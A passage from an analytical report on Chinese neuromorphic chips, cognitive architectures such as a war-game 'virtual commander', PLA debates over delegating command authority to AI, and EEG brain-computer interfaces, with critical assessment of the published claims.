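The ratio of the spiking network's work to the other network's is *T* × *p*, the average number of spikes each input sends during the run. By this measure, the spiking network does less work only if each input fires less than once on average.

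An addition uses less energy than a multiply-add, so the spiking network can fire more often before it loses its advantage. If an addition used a quarter of the energy, for instance, the spiking network's arithmetic at 20 per cent would take half the energy of the ordinary layer's, and the two would break even when 40 per cent of inputs fired at each step. But each addition also needs a weight from memory, and reading a weight takes the same energy whichever operation follows. At 20 per cent, the spiking chip reads each weight twice on average, while the ordinary chip reads it once. Where moving data uses most of the energy, as advocates of these chips say it does, the break-even point therefore stays close to 10 per cent. Ordinary chips can also save work by skipping inputs that are exactly zero, as many values inside an ordinary network are. If half the inputs were zero, the ordinary layer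 would need only 500,000 operations, and the spiking network would have to keep its firing below 5 per cent to do fewer.

A low firing rate on its own is therefore weak evidence that a network is efficient. Qu and colleagues, of Tsinghua, point out that a biological neuron usually fires no more than 100 times a second, so in a brain simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, at most 1 per cent of neurons fire at any step. But a simulated second has 10,000 steps, and a neuron that fires in 1 per cent of them still sends 100 spikes.

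Measured energy savings vary widely in the satellite experiments that Zhang Wei and colleagues collect. The European Space Agency ran a spiking network for classifying clouds on its OPS-SAT satellite, launched in 2019. An ordinary image network on the same type of reconfigurable chip was about as accurate but drew 5.91 times the power. In 2023 the Indian company TCS put a spiking cloud detector on Akida 1000, a commercial neuromorphic chip, and found it 35 times as energy-efficient as running the same task on a graphics processor (GPU). This compares two different kinds of chip, so the gain can't all be due to spikes. A spiking network from the Harbin Institute of Technology recognised objects in satellite images with 95 per cent accuracy, but used only about 30 per cent less power than a conventional network. It ran on a small GPU, which has no special circuits for spikes.

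### Why training is still difficult

To make gradient descent work on spiking networks, programmers substitute smooth curves that only approximate the true slope. In a deep network, the errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the correction signal can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. According to Zhang Wei and colleagues, such problems long limited spiking networks to simple tasks and few layers.

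Training is also harder because a weight's effects are spread over time. A weight affects a neuron's voltage at one step, part of that voltage carries over to the next, and the effect may appear as a spike several steps later. To find which weight caused an error, the training program normally has to store the state of every neuron at every step and then work backwards through all of them. A run of ten steps needs roughly ten times as much memory as a single step.

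Many engineers avoid this by training an ordinary network and converting it to a spiking one. Early conversions needed thousands of time steps to reproduce the original network's output, but recent ones need fewer than a hundred and lose almost no accuracy. Even a hundred steps can be too many. If 2 per cent of inputs fire at each of 100 steps, each input sends two spikes on average, and the example layer again needs two million additions.

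Direct training has improved much. Zhang Wei and colleagues describe one spiking network with more than 100 layers and another with 400. A later one, QKFormer, was the first directly trained spiking network to exceed 85 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-1K, a standard test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It reached this accuracy with a form of self-attention, a technique borrowed from the transformer, the type of network behind large language models. At equal accuracy, a comparable non-spiking network used two to eight times as much energy. The accuracy gap that Huo and colleagues described in 2023 has narrowed, at least for image recognition.

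Most neuromorphic chips can't do this kind of training themselves. *Direct Training High-Performance Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) finds that they mainly run pre-trained networks or learn by local rules such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Engineers therefore train a large spiking network on GPUs and copy the finished weights to the chip. A drone with such a chip might make small adjustments in the field, but engineers would have to train any complicated new skill in a data centre.

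### Tianjic: several kinds of network on one chip

The best-known Chinese neuromorphic chip is Tianjic, which Jing Pei and colleagues at Tsinghua presented in the 2019 *Nature* paper *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture*. They argued that computer scientists and neuroscientists used different kinds of network, which needed different machines, and that a chip that could run both would let researchers combine the networks.

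Each Tianjic core has four parts, three of them named after parts of a neuron. The axon block holds incoming signals and a short record of past spikes, and the dendrite block adds up the signals. The third part is the soma, or cell body, and the fourth is a router for communicating with other cores. The same circuits can work with spikes or with the ordinary numbers used in deep learning.

Pei's team demonstrated the chip on a riderless bicycle. *Advanced Computing and Related Applications Leveraging Brain-inspired Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) lists the job each network did. A spiking network recognised voice commands. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, processed pictures and detected targets. A continuous attractor network, a model from neuroscience, tracked a person, and a multilayer perceptron, one of the oldest and simplest types of neural network, handled balance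 and steering. The list also includes a long short-term memory network for language.

The experiment was a good demonstration of flexible hardware, and running such different networks side by side on one low-power chip is useful in any robot. But each network had its own job. General intelligence would require using what one network had learned to take on a task that none of them had been designed for, and the bicycle did not do this. The word "general" in the paper's title therefore greatly overstates what the experiment showed.

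*Research and development of the first heterogeneous fusion neuromorphic computer*, from Tsinghua University's centre for brain-inspired computing (CBICR), mostly describes practical results. It quotes Catherine Schuman of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States as saying that the platform supports "more general computation and broader applications", which is praise for general-purpose hardware. Beijing Lingxi Technology, a company that grew out of the project, sells a successor chip, the KA200, for AI, brain simulation and cloud computing.

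CBICR also says that teams at Intel, IBM and the University of Manchester have adopted its hybrid architecture. Qu and colleagues, who include one of Tianjic's own researchers, write only that Manchester's SpiNNaker 2 and Intel's Loihi 2 both added features for ordinary deep networks. Loihi 2, for example, lets a spike carry a whole number instead of just a yes or no. Makers of neuromorphic chips have been moving towards deep learning, whether or not CBICR influenced them.

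### Darwin Monkey: two billion neurons

Zhejiang University instead built a very large machine out of spiking chips. Ma, Jin and colleagues (*Darwin3*, 2024) developed the university's current chip, Darwin3, with Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that the university, the provincial government and Alibaba jointly fund. Programmers control the chip with ten main instructions designed for spiking networks. For example, one adjusts a neuron's membrane voltage and another generates a spike. Programmers can combine these instructions to set up different neuron models, rather than being limited to one built into the hardware.

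In 2025 the university combined 960 of these chips into a computer called Darwin Monkey. It has more than two billion artificial neurons and over 100 billion synapses, according to figures from the university and the *South China Morning Post* relayed by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce in *Brain-like computer could shake-up future of AI*. Intel's Hala Point, which went to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons.

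The university's comparison of Darwin Monkey's neuron count to a macaque's is loose, since a rhesus macaque has roughly six billion neurons in its whole brain. The connections differ even more, as Darwin Monkey has about 50 synapses per neuron, while a neuron in a primate's cortex typically has thousands. The artificial neurons are also far simpler than real ones. Qu and colleagues cite research in which a detailed model of a single neuron had about the same computing ability as an artificial network five to eight layers deep.

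According to the Chamber, the machine has generated content, reasoned logically and done mathematics using a "brain-like large model" from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's published language models are transformers, which are brain-like only in the broad sense that all deep learning is. Its largest models at the time had 671 billion weights, over six times the number of synapses reported for Darwin Monkey, so the engineers probably ran a smaller or heavily modified version. The model's ability to reason and do mathematics came from its training. The engineers showed that a neuromorphic computer can run a language model, which could become important if it used much less power than GPUs. The Chamber's account gives no power measurements or test scores for these tasks.

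Zhejiang University also wants to use the machine to simulate the brains of macaques, mice and zebrafish. The machine's many synapses and flexible neuron models are an advantage for neuroscience, and these simulations could succeed without it being intelligent.

### The June 2026 survey

The survey by Gao Bin and seven colleagues is the clearest account of what defence engineers think is holding the field back. Gao and Wu Huaqiang work at Tsinghua's School of Integrated Circuits, and Gao also has a post at Qiyuan Laboratory, where Lü Yashuai works. Wang Lei lists both Qiyuan and the AMS defence innovation institute, and Yang Zhijie lists only the AMS institute. Wei Yi, Shi Wei and Gong Rui belong to NUDT's computer college and to a key laboratory for advanced microprocessors.

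Gao and colleagues examined 500 publications and found that over 42 per cent covered hardware, while under 5 per cent covered compilers and related software. They blame this imbalance on the lack of a common instruction set. Laptop programs run on both Intel and AMD processors because both accept the same basic instructions. Without a shared set, a team that switches to a different neuromorphic chip may have to rewrite its software, and a compiler written for one chip does not work for another. Gao and colleagues argue that the field should start with a shared instruction set if it is to move from prototypes to large-scale use.

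The survey follows the whole path from the mathematical model to the finished system. It sorts processors into four types:

- dedicated chips, whose circuits do one kind of spiking computation
- programmable processors
- chips that compute inside their memory
- hybrids that combine different kinds of processor

On software, it covers compilers, programming frameworks and the runtime environment, the programs that manage a chip while it works. Its four areas of application range from vision on small devices to biological signals, such as recordings from the brain or muscles. It lists two expected trends, the use of large language models in hardware design and the standardisation of instruction sets.

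The diagnosis is plausible, but the count of papers doesn't prove it. Software may be scarce because training is difficult, or because few customers have bought the chips and so few programmers have a reason to write for them. Several groups have already proposed standards, and the hard part may be getting rival laboratories to accept one. Intel released Lava, a framework intended to work across platforms, in 2021. Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues (2023), a group drawn from Europe, North America and China, proposed what they called a unified instruction set in *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation*. Qu and colleagues have their own scheme for separating software from hardware. In *Distributed Computing-Oriented ISA Design for Brain-Inspired Intelligence CPU*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (January 2026) added 12 brain-inspired instructions to an existing Chinese instruction set, and stressed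 that their design was easy to deploy and under domestic control.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge two grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic research, and one from a programme for national defence key laboratories. The defence grant shows that a military funder thought this research worth supporting, but not what it wants the chips for, and the abstract mentions no weapon or command system. A common instruction set would appeal to any armed force because it could then change chip suppliers without rewriting its software.

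### What the NUDT and AMS engineers have measured

Yang Zhijie, Wang Lei and Shi Wei, who all co-wrote the survey, had already worked together on a chip design. *Asynchronous Network-on-Chip Architecture for Neuromorphic Processor* (2023), which they wrote with colleagues, presents NosralC, a communication network for a neuromorphic processor with many cores. Yang was then a doctoral student, and the paper's contact address was at NUDT. The civilian National Key Research and Development Programs funded the work.

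Most processors have a central clock signal that keeps every circuit in step. In a large chip, the signal is difficult to deliver everywhere at the right moment, and delivering it uses power. A chip with no clock avoids the problem, but standard design software is poorly suited to such chips. As a compromise, Yang and colleagues kept a clock in each core and router in NosralC but used none for the links between routers. Over a link, the sender signals that data is ready and the receiver confirms that it has arrived.

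They built the design on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire for testing, and compared it with a version that used a single clock throughout. The test network was a liquid state machine, a pool of spiking neurons with fixed random connections. Engineers only have to train its output layer, which avoids most of the training problems described above. The pool had 1,000 neurons, of which 800 excited their neighbours and 200 inhibited them.

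There were four sets of test data. Two consisted of spoken digits. The others were hand gestures filmed with an event camera, and handwritten digits converted into spikes. The average results were:

| Measure | Single-clock version | NosralC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power | 184.8 mW | 114.3 mW | −38.1% |
| Static power | 164.0 mW | 96.1 mW | −41.4% |
| Dynamic power | 20.8 mW | 18.2 mW | −12.4% |
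| Delay | 1,072.9 cycles | 998.7 cycles | −6.9% |
| Throughput | 6.7 packets per cycle | 6.6 packets per cycle | −1.6% |
| Energy efficiency (million operations per watt) | 497.4 | 703.3 | +41.4% |

Cutting power by 38 per cent with less than 6 per cent more circuitry is a solid engineering result. More surprisingly, about 68 of the 70 milliwatts saved were static power, which a chip draws whether or not it is doing any work. The spikes used little power in either version. Sparse firing can reduce only dynamic power, which was about a ninth of the total in the single-clock design. FPGAs draw a lot of static power, so the balance might be different in a custom chip, but the operation count in the previous example clearly leaves out much of a real chip's power use.

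The prototype was also small and slow, with 256 nodes and a clock speed of 20 megahertz. IBM's TrueNorth, a finished chip manufactured years earlier, has 4,096 cores. The comparison measures how well the design carries spikes between cores, not whether the spiking network recognises digits better than an ordinary one would.

Other NUDT researchers have worked on the same communication problem in software. A poor arrangement of neurons sends spikes back and forth across the chip, which wastes time and energy. Xiao, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Optimal Mapping of Spiking Neural Network to Neuromorphic Hardware for Edge-AI*, describe NeuMap, a program that decides which neurons go on which core. It estimates the traffic between neurons, divides the network into clusters that fit the cores, and then searches for a good place to put each cluster. Shiying Wang of NUDT starts one step earlier and generates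 the liquid state machine so that most of its connections stay within a core. Both expect the chips to do modest work. Shiying Wang gives classification as the typical task, and Xiao and colleagues have sensors and small networked devices in mind.

*Unicorn* (2022) describes a processor, also funded by the National Key R&D Program, with 36,000 neurons and 45 million synapses, in which a neuron can send its spikes to any number of others. On a network in which each neuron had many connections, it used at most half the energy of the best existing neuromorphic processor, and in some cases less than a fifth. A military buyer can't judge from that comparison whether a spiking chip is better than a good conventional processor. Modern language models have billions of weights, and even a small one would need dozens of chips with Unicorn's capacity just to store them.

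### Low-power sensors or general intelligence?

Engineers in the field make large claims about what the technology could do in future. Huo and colleagues, two of them at the PLA Information Engineering University, think spiking networks have important potential to imitate human learning, memory, reasoning, judgement and decision-making. Qu and colleagues describe brain-inspired computing as a technology for developing AGI efficiently. *An overview of brain-like computing* suggests several military uses, including recognising targets in the sky with very little delay and making decisions on a future battlefield.

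There is some evidence that neuromorphic chips could help with target recognition. The task resembles the image tests on which spiking networks now do well, and an event-driven chip suits a sensor that detects nothing most of the time. The US Air Force signed a contract with IBM in 2014 for low-power recognition of high-altitude targets, and in 2017 its research laboratory began building a supercomputer from TrueNorth chips. There is no comparable evidence for battlefield decisions. None of the work described here has tested a spiking chip on planning an operation, weighing doubtful intelligence or any other part of a commander's job.

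Satellites are probably a better guide to what these chips could offer defence users in the near term. Zhang Wei and colleagues note that the computers now on satellites are too weak for large models, and that a satellite can wait a long time for contact with the ground. They want satellites to learn to recognise new kinds of object on their own, which they say matters for disaster relief and for monitoring military targets. In their proposal, a ground station trains a large spiking network, compresses it and sends it to the satellite. The satellite adapts it to new objects without labelled examples and sends back selected data, which the ground station uses to train a better version for both. The system is still only a proposal. They report that Chinese research on brain-inspired computing for satellites is mostly still at the ground-test stage, while American and European agencies have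 already flown experiments. They also judge that even Loihi 2 isn't powerful enough for complicated spiking networks.

To run a general model aboard a vehicle or aircraft on such a chip, engineers would have to convert a capable large model into a spiking one, keep the average number of spikes per input low enough to save energy, and fit all the weights into memory close to the processors. QKFormer's accuracy and energy use are encouraging, but it only classifies photographs. Darwin Monkey has run some form of language model, but it uses 960 chips, far too many for a drone.

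## Cognitive architectures and machine commanders

A neuromorphic chip can run a network, but someone still has to work out how perception, memory and judgement fit together. In a cognitive architecture, programmers settle this in advance by fixing a set of modules and the routes between them. The best-known Chinese military example is a "virtual commander" that engineers at the NDU's Joint Operations College designed for campaign-level war games. They based it on a psychological theory of how experienced people make decisions. There is no public evidence that the program can do anything outside a simulator. PLA authors also write about a future "command brain" or "combat brain", by which most mean a central command system. They disagree about how much it should decide by itself.

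### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a brigade is defending a river with two crossing points, one in the north and one in the south. Its single reserve force cannot cover both. The numbers in this example are made up.

One drone films tanks driving towards the northern crossing, and another briefly films bridging equipment under trees in the south. The perception module turns these reports into a picture of the situation, which might be as simple as a list: tanks, north, moving, 90 per cent certain; engineers, south, halted, 60 per cent certain.

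The memory module then searches for similar past cases, for instance by counting shared features such as the terrain, the time of day and the types of unit. It finds five close matches. In three of them, the northern column was a feint and the main attack came in the south.

The reasoning module takes this as its starting estimate: odds of 3 to 2 on a southern attack, or 60 per cent. Then a patrol finds fresh tank tracks leading south. If such tracks are three times as likely before a southern attack as before a northern one, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by three:

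3/2 × 3 = 9/2

The chance of a southern attack is now 9 in 11, or about 82 per cent.

The decision module has three plans to choose from, and an estimate of how many vehicles the brigade would lose under each. Weighting those losses by the two probabilities gives an expected loss:

| Where the reserve goes | Loss if the attack is in the north | Loss if it is in the south | Expected loss before the patrol's report | Expected loss after it |
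|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 60 | 40 | 51 |
| South | 50 | 10 | 26 | 17 |
| Midway | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Before the report, the program would have kept the reserve midway, by a narrow margin. Now it sends the reserve south. If the attack comes there, the program stores the case with its outcome and will start from odds of 4 to 2 the next time a similar picture appears. An enemy who understood this could create the same picture and then attack in the north.

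Programmers can let a module learn from data, write its rules by hand, or mix the two. A plausible division would be:

| Module | Learned from data | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Recognising vehicles in drone film | Treating two reports from nearly the same place as one unit |
| Memory | Which past cases count as alike | The list of features that describe a case |
| Reasoning | How often tracks precede an attack | What enemy doctrine prescribes |
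| Decision | Loss estimates from simulated battles | The permitted plans |
| Updating memory | New cases and their outcomes | When to store or delete a case |

Much of the program's apparent judgement therefore comes from the people who filled in the right-hand column. If nobody had listed "mine the southern crossing" as a permitted plan, the program would not propose it.

Experienced officers seldom compare plans in a table. In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and found that they usually recognised a situation as familiar, thought of one plan that suited it, imagined carrying it out and went ahead if they saw nothing wrong. His account became a central part of naturalistic decision theory, the study of how people decide under pressure. A brigade commander deciding this way might remember a battle in which a reserve held midway had worked, expect to lose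 25 vehicles, find that acceptable and give the order. The commander would not go on to consider the southern plan, with its expected loss of 17. The method gives up some quality for speed, and it depends heavily on having the right memories.

### The virtual commander in Shijiazhuang

Jia, Ming and Ge (2025), of the Joint Operations College's site in Shijiazhuang, Hebei province, base their model in *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* on naturalistic decision theory. The PLA tests its plans for joint operations in computer simulations, and Jia and colleagues complain that the simulated headquarters cannot make intelligent decisions. A human commander can fill the role, but EurAsian Times, in *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*, reports that too few commanders are available. A program in command would let engineers run the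 same plan repeatedly without anyone operating the simulation.

In their abstract, Jia and colleagues define the virtual commander's role, set out a framework, and describe separate models of the commander's thinking, behaviour and place in the simulation. They call this a feasible solution. The abstract includes no test results.

The more colourful details come from the press. Chen (2024) first reported the story in the *South China Morning Post* in June 2024, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*. Chen dates the paper to May 2024, but the journal's index lists it in the February 2025 issue, so the May version was probably an advance online copy.

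According to the EurAsian Times, the program plans by recalling similar decisions from memory. Its default character is that of a seasoned strategist who is calm, steady and not impulsive, but operators can adjust it. The EurAsian Times also describes versions that imitate the famous generals Peng Dehuai, who took risks in the Korean War, and Lin Biao, who was more cautious. Jia and colleagues' abstract mentions no generals, so these two may be a journalist's illustration of how commanders differ.

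A personality setting could be as simple as one line of code that changes the commander's decision rule. In the river example, a bold commander might minimize expected loss and send the reserve south, accepting the loss of 50 vehicles if the attack comes in the north. A cautious one might consider only the worst case and keep the reserve midway, which limits the loss to 25.

The designers also made the program forget by limiting the size of its store of knowledge. When the store is full, the program deletes something, which can change a decision. If the river program had lost two of its three memories of feints, it would have started from odds of 1 to 2, the tank tracks would have raised them only to 3 to 2, and the reserve would have stayed midway. The purpose of forgetting is to find out how a plan would fare under a human general, since a simulated commander that remembered everything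 would make the plan look better than it is.

There is little evidence of how well the program performed. Chen writes that it held supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA and learned quickly from them. The EurAsian Times adds that it identified new threats and devised plans to meet them without human involvement. Neither gives the number of games, how often the program won, or how it compared with an officer playing the same side. Since the abstract describes a design, some of these statements may be about what the program was meant to do.

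A similar confusion arose in January 2024, when the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, citing a paper in the same journal, *Command Control & Simulation*. Pekingnology checked the paper for *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) and found neither a military AI nor any experiment with the models. Baidu's shares had meanwhile fallen 11.5 per cent in a day. The report on the virtual commander is better supported, because the abstract confirms the central idea, but the claims about the program's performance should count for little until someone publishes figures.

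The claim to be the "world's first" is also doubtful. *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS* (Vakas, Prince and colleagues, 2001) described an American simulation of joint warfare in which one module assessed the situation and chose a course of action, and another biased the choice according to the commander's leadership style. By 2002 an American researcher had also programmed a simulated joint task force commander to decide by recognition. Jia and colleagues may have combined these ideas better or on a larger scale, but the ideas were more than twenty years old.

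Chen explains the program's confinement to the laboratory by the principle that the Party commands the gun: only the CMC may mobilise the PLA, and China forbids AI to lead its forces. A more practical explanation is that the program is meant to replace missing players in a simulation. It would also be hard to use elsewhere. Because the simulation system cannot work from ordinary text, a companion paper, *Research on structural representation method of joint operational plan for simulation experimentation* (Jia, Ge and Ming, 2025), proposes a way to convert a written plan into linked tasks and a network of data. A real headquarters produces a stream of orders, reports and phone calls, all of which would need the same treatment. The political rule would start to matter if someone tried to connect the program to real units.

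### From one war game to another

A cognitive architecture can be general even when the knowledge in it is not. American researchers began developing Soar in the 1980s as a model of thought in general. Wu, Sun and Zhao (2013), in *The Application of Soar in Surface Warship CGF Defense Decision-Making Behavior Modeling*, used it to control the air defences of a simulated warship, and reported that the ship's decisions were correct. Other engineers have used Soar to fly simulated aircraft. It is 通用 ("general") in the engineer's sense of a reusable tool, but someone has to supply the rules for dealing with incoming missiles, and those rules are useless for planning a landing.

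The same is true of the framework in He, Guo and colleagues (2021), *Modeling Research of Cognition Behavior for Intelligent Wargaming*. They divide a simulated headquarters into situation awareness, planning and control, and supply it with a knowledge graph, a web of linked facts such as which radar guides which missile. They describe the graph as oriented to the scenario, which suggests that a new scenario needs a new graph. They call the framework AOS, short for "Actor-Operations-Scene". *The Research on AOS Cognitive Modeling and Construction Method* (2025) expands AOS as "Agent-Objective-Scene" and still includes military knowledge graphs in the design.

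Learning from examples could reduce the need for hand-written knowledge. Li, Xu and Wu (2024), in *A decision-making method based on generative adversarial imitation learning*, point out that commanders find their experience hard to put into words and that recorded decisions are scarce. Their method trains two networks against each other. One generates decisions, and the other learns to distinguish them from experts' decisions. When the second network can no longer do so, the first imitates the experts well. This avoids the need to write rules for expertise that officers cannot explain, but it makes the program depend on the situations those experts faced in the simulator, which may be limited when there are few samples.

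*Chinese AI plays war games like a human* (Chen, 2023) describes AlphaWar, a program that learns from military strategists or by playing against itself. Strategists who had played many rounds with or against it failed to identify it as a machine, and its developers announced that it had passed the Turing test. The original Turing test allows conversation on any subject, but this one covered only moves in a war game, so passing it does not show general intelligence. AlphaWar was still worse than the best human players at coordinating units and using weapons.

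War games are a harder test for AI than board games. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, list several differences from games such as Go and StarCraft: the two sides are unequal, chance works more as it does in reality, and decisions carry high risks. Unequal sides make one of the usual training methods less effective, because a program that has mastered the defender's role has not learned the attacker's. Hsieh (2021), in *From Chess to Warfighting*, argues that AI has to be proven in computer war games before it can contribute to military decisions. That is a sensible minimum, but people write the rules of a war game, and a program can learn to exploit them.

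A better test of generality would be to take a virtual commander that had learned one campaign, such as an island landing, and put it in charge of another, such as a fight in the mountains, on a different simulator and with no new hand-written rules. It would be real evidence of generality if the program did nearly as well as officers making the same switch. Jia and colleagues do not claim such a result in their abstract. These trials may become easier to arrange if developers adopt the common overall architecture in a standard from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025), because they could then move one program between games with less rebuilding.

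### What PLA authors mean by a "brain"

Of the military "brains" in this literature, the "combat brain" (作战大脑) depends most clearly on neuroscience. The NUDT scholars who describe it, cited by Kania, envision linking commanders' brains through brain-computer interfaces. Even this concept uses human brains rather than copying their design.

The "command brain" (指挥大脑) of Xu Chunlei and two co-authors is harder to classify. In a *PLA Daily* essay of January 2020, which Iida summarises, they describe today's command systems as external tools for the brain and say future ones will fuse with the commander's brain and extend it. Taken literally, this would require a brain-computer interface. But they also describe people and machines deciding jointly, which officers could do with a screen and keyboard. Iida mentions no mechanism for the fusion, so this is probably a metaphor for very close cooperation.

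The "cloud brain" proposed by Li Minghai of the NDU is a network hub that connects scattered units, gathers their information and controls them. It can rebuild its connections after a cyberattack and keep working, but nothing in it comes from neuroscience. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, expects the PLA to exploit weaknesses in American and NATO command systems in a crisis. A PLA with such plans has good reason to worry about its own hub, so the cloud brain's resilience would matter.

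A May 2021 essay in *PLA Daily* takes the brain metaphor furthest. In it, sensors are "touch nodes", communications links are nerves, and intelligent technology improves the cognition of the army's "brain". The actual technologies it describes are sensor networks, data, models and algorithms.

In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) calls AI-enabled command and control a "battle brain" in the subtitle and a "command brain" in the summary. Nouwens finds that PLA researchers see it as the next development after unmanned systems, though a distant one. The obstacles include unreliable AI, biased outputs and a shortage of trustworthy data and skilled people. Simulations could help by training officers who have never fought a war and by generating data for the command brain. A virtual commander could produce that data in bulk, but the data would reflect its designers'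 assumptions about how battles go, and a command brain trained on it would inherit them.

### How much should the machine decide?

The usual argument for machine decisions is speed. According to the *PLA Daily* essay of May 2021, the combat decision cycle, from observing to acting, took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, in Nagorno-Karabakh, drones could find and strike a target almost at once. The writer concludes that decisions based only on a commander's experience already look dull and slow. The figures don't fully support this, because they look like times for finding and hitting a single target, which sensors and communications can shorten without any machine judgement. Planning a campaign still takes far longer than ten minutes.

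Yuan Yi, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of AMS offered a compromise in their *PLA Daily* essay of April 2019. According to Iida's summary, they divide decisions by level. At the tactical level, which includes choosing a target and giving permission to fire, they say machines react so much faster than people that authority is already moving to them. They would give the intelligent system command of air defence, missile defence and network defence, because slow human control could lose the battle. At the campaign level, which covers planning, assigning tasks and allocating resources, they would give machines partial authority. Strategic decisions, such as senior appointments, when to start or end a war, and the use of weapons of mass destruction, should stay with people however good AI becomes.

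They also make exceptions at the tactical level, where people should directly command any action that is politically sensitive, has a special purpose or takes place in complicated surroundings. This is sensible, but it weakens the argument from speed. If a missile defence system has seconds to react, nobody has time to consider whether a launch is politically sensitive. Commanders would have to mark out beforehand the places and periods in which the machine may not fire, and an enemy could attack in one of them.

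Other writers in the same newspaper disagree about whether AI could replace human commanders. Li Minghai expects that advances in neural networks will eventually let AI develop itself and make strategic decisions with no human involved. Wang Ronghui, of the PLA's academy for armoured forces, argues that people will remain the designers and commanders of war because machines cannot surpass human creativity or the ability to improvise. A *PLA Daily* essay of July 2019 takes a middle position, that an intelligent weapon takes over some human functions and so extends the human brain, without making people less important. Its author calls military AI a double-edged sword. Several writers whom Iida cites raise a more practical concern, that an algorithm built on fixed assumptions may fail when something unexpected happens or the enemy feeds it false information.

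Later authors have not settled the matter. Sun Yazhou, Li Xiaosong and colleagues, all at AMS, write in *类ChatGPT赋能指挥控制的情报提升和情报局限* (2024) that tools like ChatGPT could greatly improve the intelligence available to commanders or lead to catastrophe. In *Artificial intelligence technology, a powerful weapon for strengthening the military* (2026), Sun Bolin expects AI to become so closely coupled to command and control that the whole system will need reshaping. Someone can want a great deal of AI in a headquarters and still want a person to sign every order, and these authors often don't say whether a person should.

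Iida found that many PLA writers insisted on human control at high levels, but that they had not agreed on how to divide the work between people and machines or what to call the arrangement. Iida also cites the Japanese scholar Asano Ryō, who sees a split between enthusiastic theorists and more reluctant practitioners. Essays in *PLA Daily* may therefore overstate how much authority serving commanders are ready to give up.

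The virtual commander has full authority in the simulator, although it works at the campaign level, where Yuan and co-authors would transfer only some authority. If the PLA tests its plans mainly under a machine's command, officers may start to prefer plans that a machine can carry out, even if no one has decided to hand over authority.

Observers who doubt that the PLA would let a machine command usually cite Party control. Nouwens lists political risk among the obstacles, but also suggests that if corruption among senior officers continues, China's leaders might turn to AI-enabled command to bypass generals whose loyalty they doubt. The leaders would then have to trust the engineers who write the software and choose its data.

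## Joining human brains to machines

Hybrid intelligence offers a way to avoid the question of whether a machine should command, because a person stays in the system. Engineers try to connect person and machine so closely that they work as one. The idea's most senior military advocate was Liu Guozhi of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission. In remarks published by the state broadcaster CCTV in October 2017 and translated by Kania, Liu called a human-machine hybrid the highest form of future intelligence. He also said that combining human and machine intelligence gives the best result, which would make a general machine working alone second best.

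Liu's opinion matters more than a professor's because the commission funds research and, Kania reports, counts human-machine fusion among the priorities of its expert groups. Civilian policy had similar priorities. The national AI plan of July 2017 names eight areas of basic theory, and according to NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the American National Defense University, hybrid intelligence and brain-like computing are two of these areas.

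Hu Dewen, who built up NUDT's work on brain-computer interfaces, wants the PLA to pursue artificial, biological and hybrid intelligence together and to study how they relate. *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hu joined the PLA in 1986, spent a year at the University of Sheffield in the 1990s and has written more than 300 papers. Hu's argument is available in English only in Kania's short summary, but one laboratory might want to pursue all three because designers of brain-computer interfaces have to know what the brain's signals look like and need machine learning to decode them.

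Chinese authors use "hybrid" loosely. Zheng, Liu and Ren (2017), in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, apply it both to systems that keep a person in the loop and to software that has a built-in model of human cognition but no person connected to it. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* divides the work between people and machines. People lead when a task is open-ended and uncertain, machines lead when it is more predictable, and they share the decision when their strengths complement each other. None of this requires a link to the brain. Kania takes Liu's idea to include brain-computer interfaces, and a *PLA Daily* essay of March 2018 that she cites said commanders would exercise command through "brain-machine integration".

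### From the scalp to a command

Most Chinese research of this kind uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. For example, an operator might steer a drone by looking at one of four squares on a screen, each flickering at a different rate (8, 10, 12 or 15 times a second).

1. **Electrodes.** A cap holds electrodes against the operator's scalp. They pick up voltages of a few millionths of a volt, which large groups of neurons produce by acting together.
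2. **Filtering.** Software removes the hum of the mains supply, slow drift caused by sweat, and the much larger signals from blinking and clenching the jaw.
3. **Feature extraction.** When someone watches a flickering light, the visual part of the brain responds at the same frequency. The program measures the signal at the four frequencies and gets 1.1, 0.9, 3.2 and 1.0.
4. **Classification.** The 12-per-second signal is far ahead of the others, so the program concludes that the operator is looking at that square. If no signal were clearly ahead, it would wait for more data.
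5. **Command.** That square means "turn left". The program sends the order, the drone's autopilot works out what to do with the motors, and the operator watches the result.

Engineers call this response a steady-state visual evoked potential, or SSVEP. Other interfaces use the P300, a voltage bump about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something they were waiting for, such as a flash on the letter they want. Others use motor imagery. Imagining a hand movement weakens a rhythm over the part of the brain that controls that hand.

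In the drone example, the program detects which square has the operator's attention, and a programmer has decided what that square means. The program does not decode the thought "turn left" itself. The skull also blurs the signal. Hannas and colleagues found a striking number of Chinese papers on improving EEG decoding, which they attributed to EEG's poor signal quality.

### How much information gets through

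Engineers compare interfaces by their information transfer rate. If a user chooses among *N* options and the program reads the choice correctly with probability *P*, each selection carries

*B* = log₂*N* + *P* log₂*P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)]

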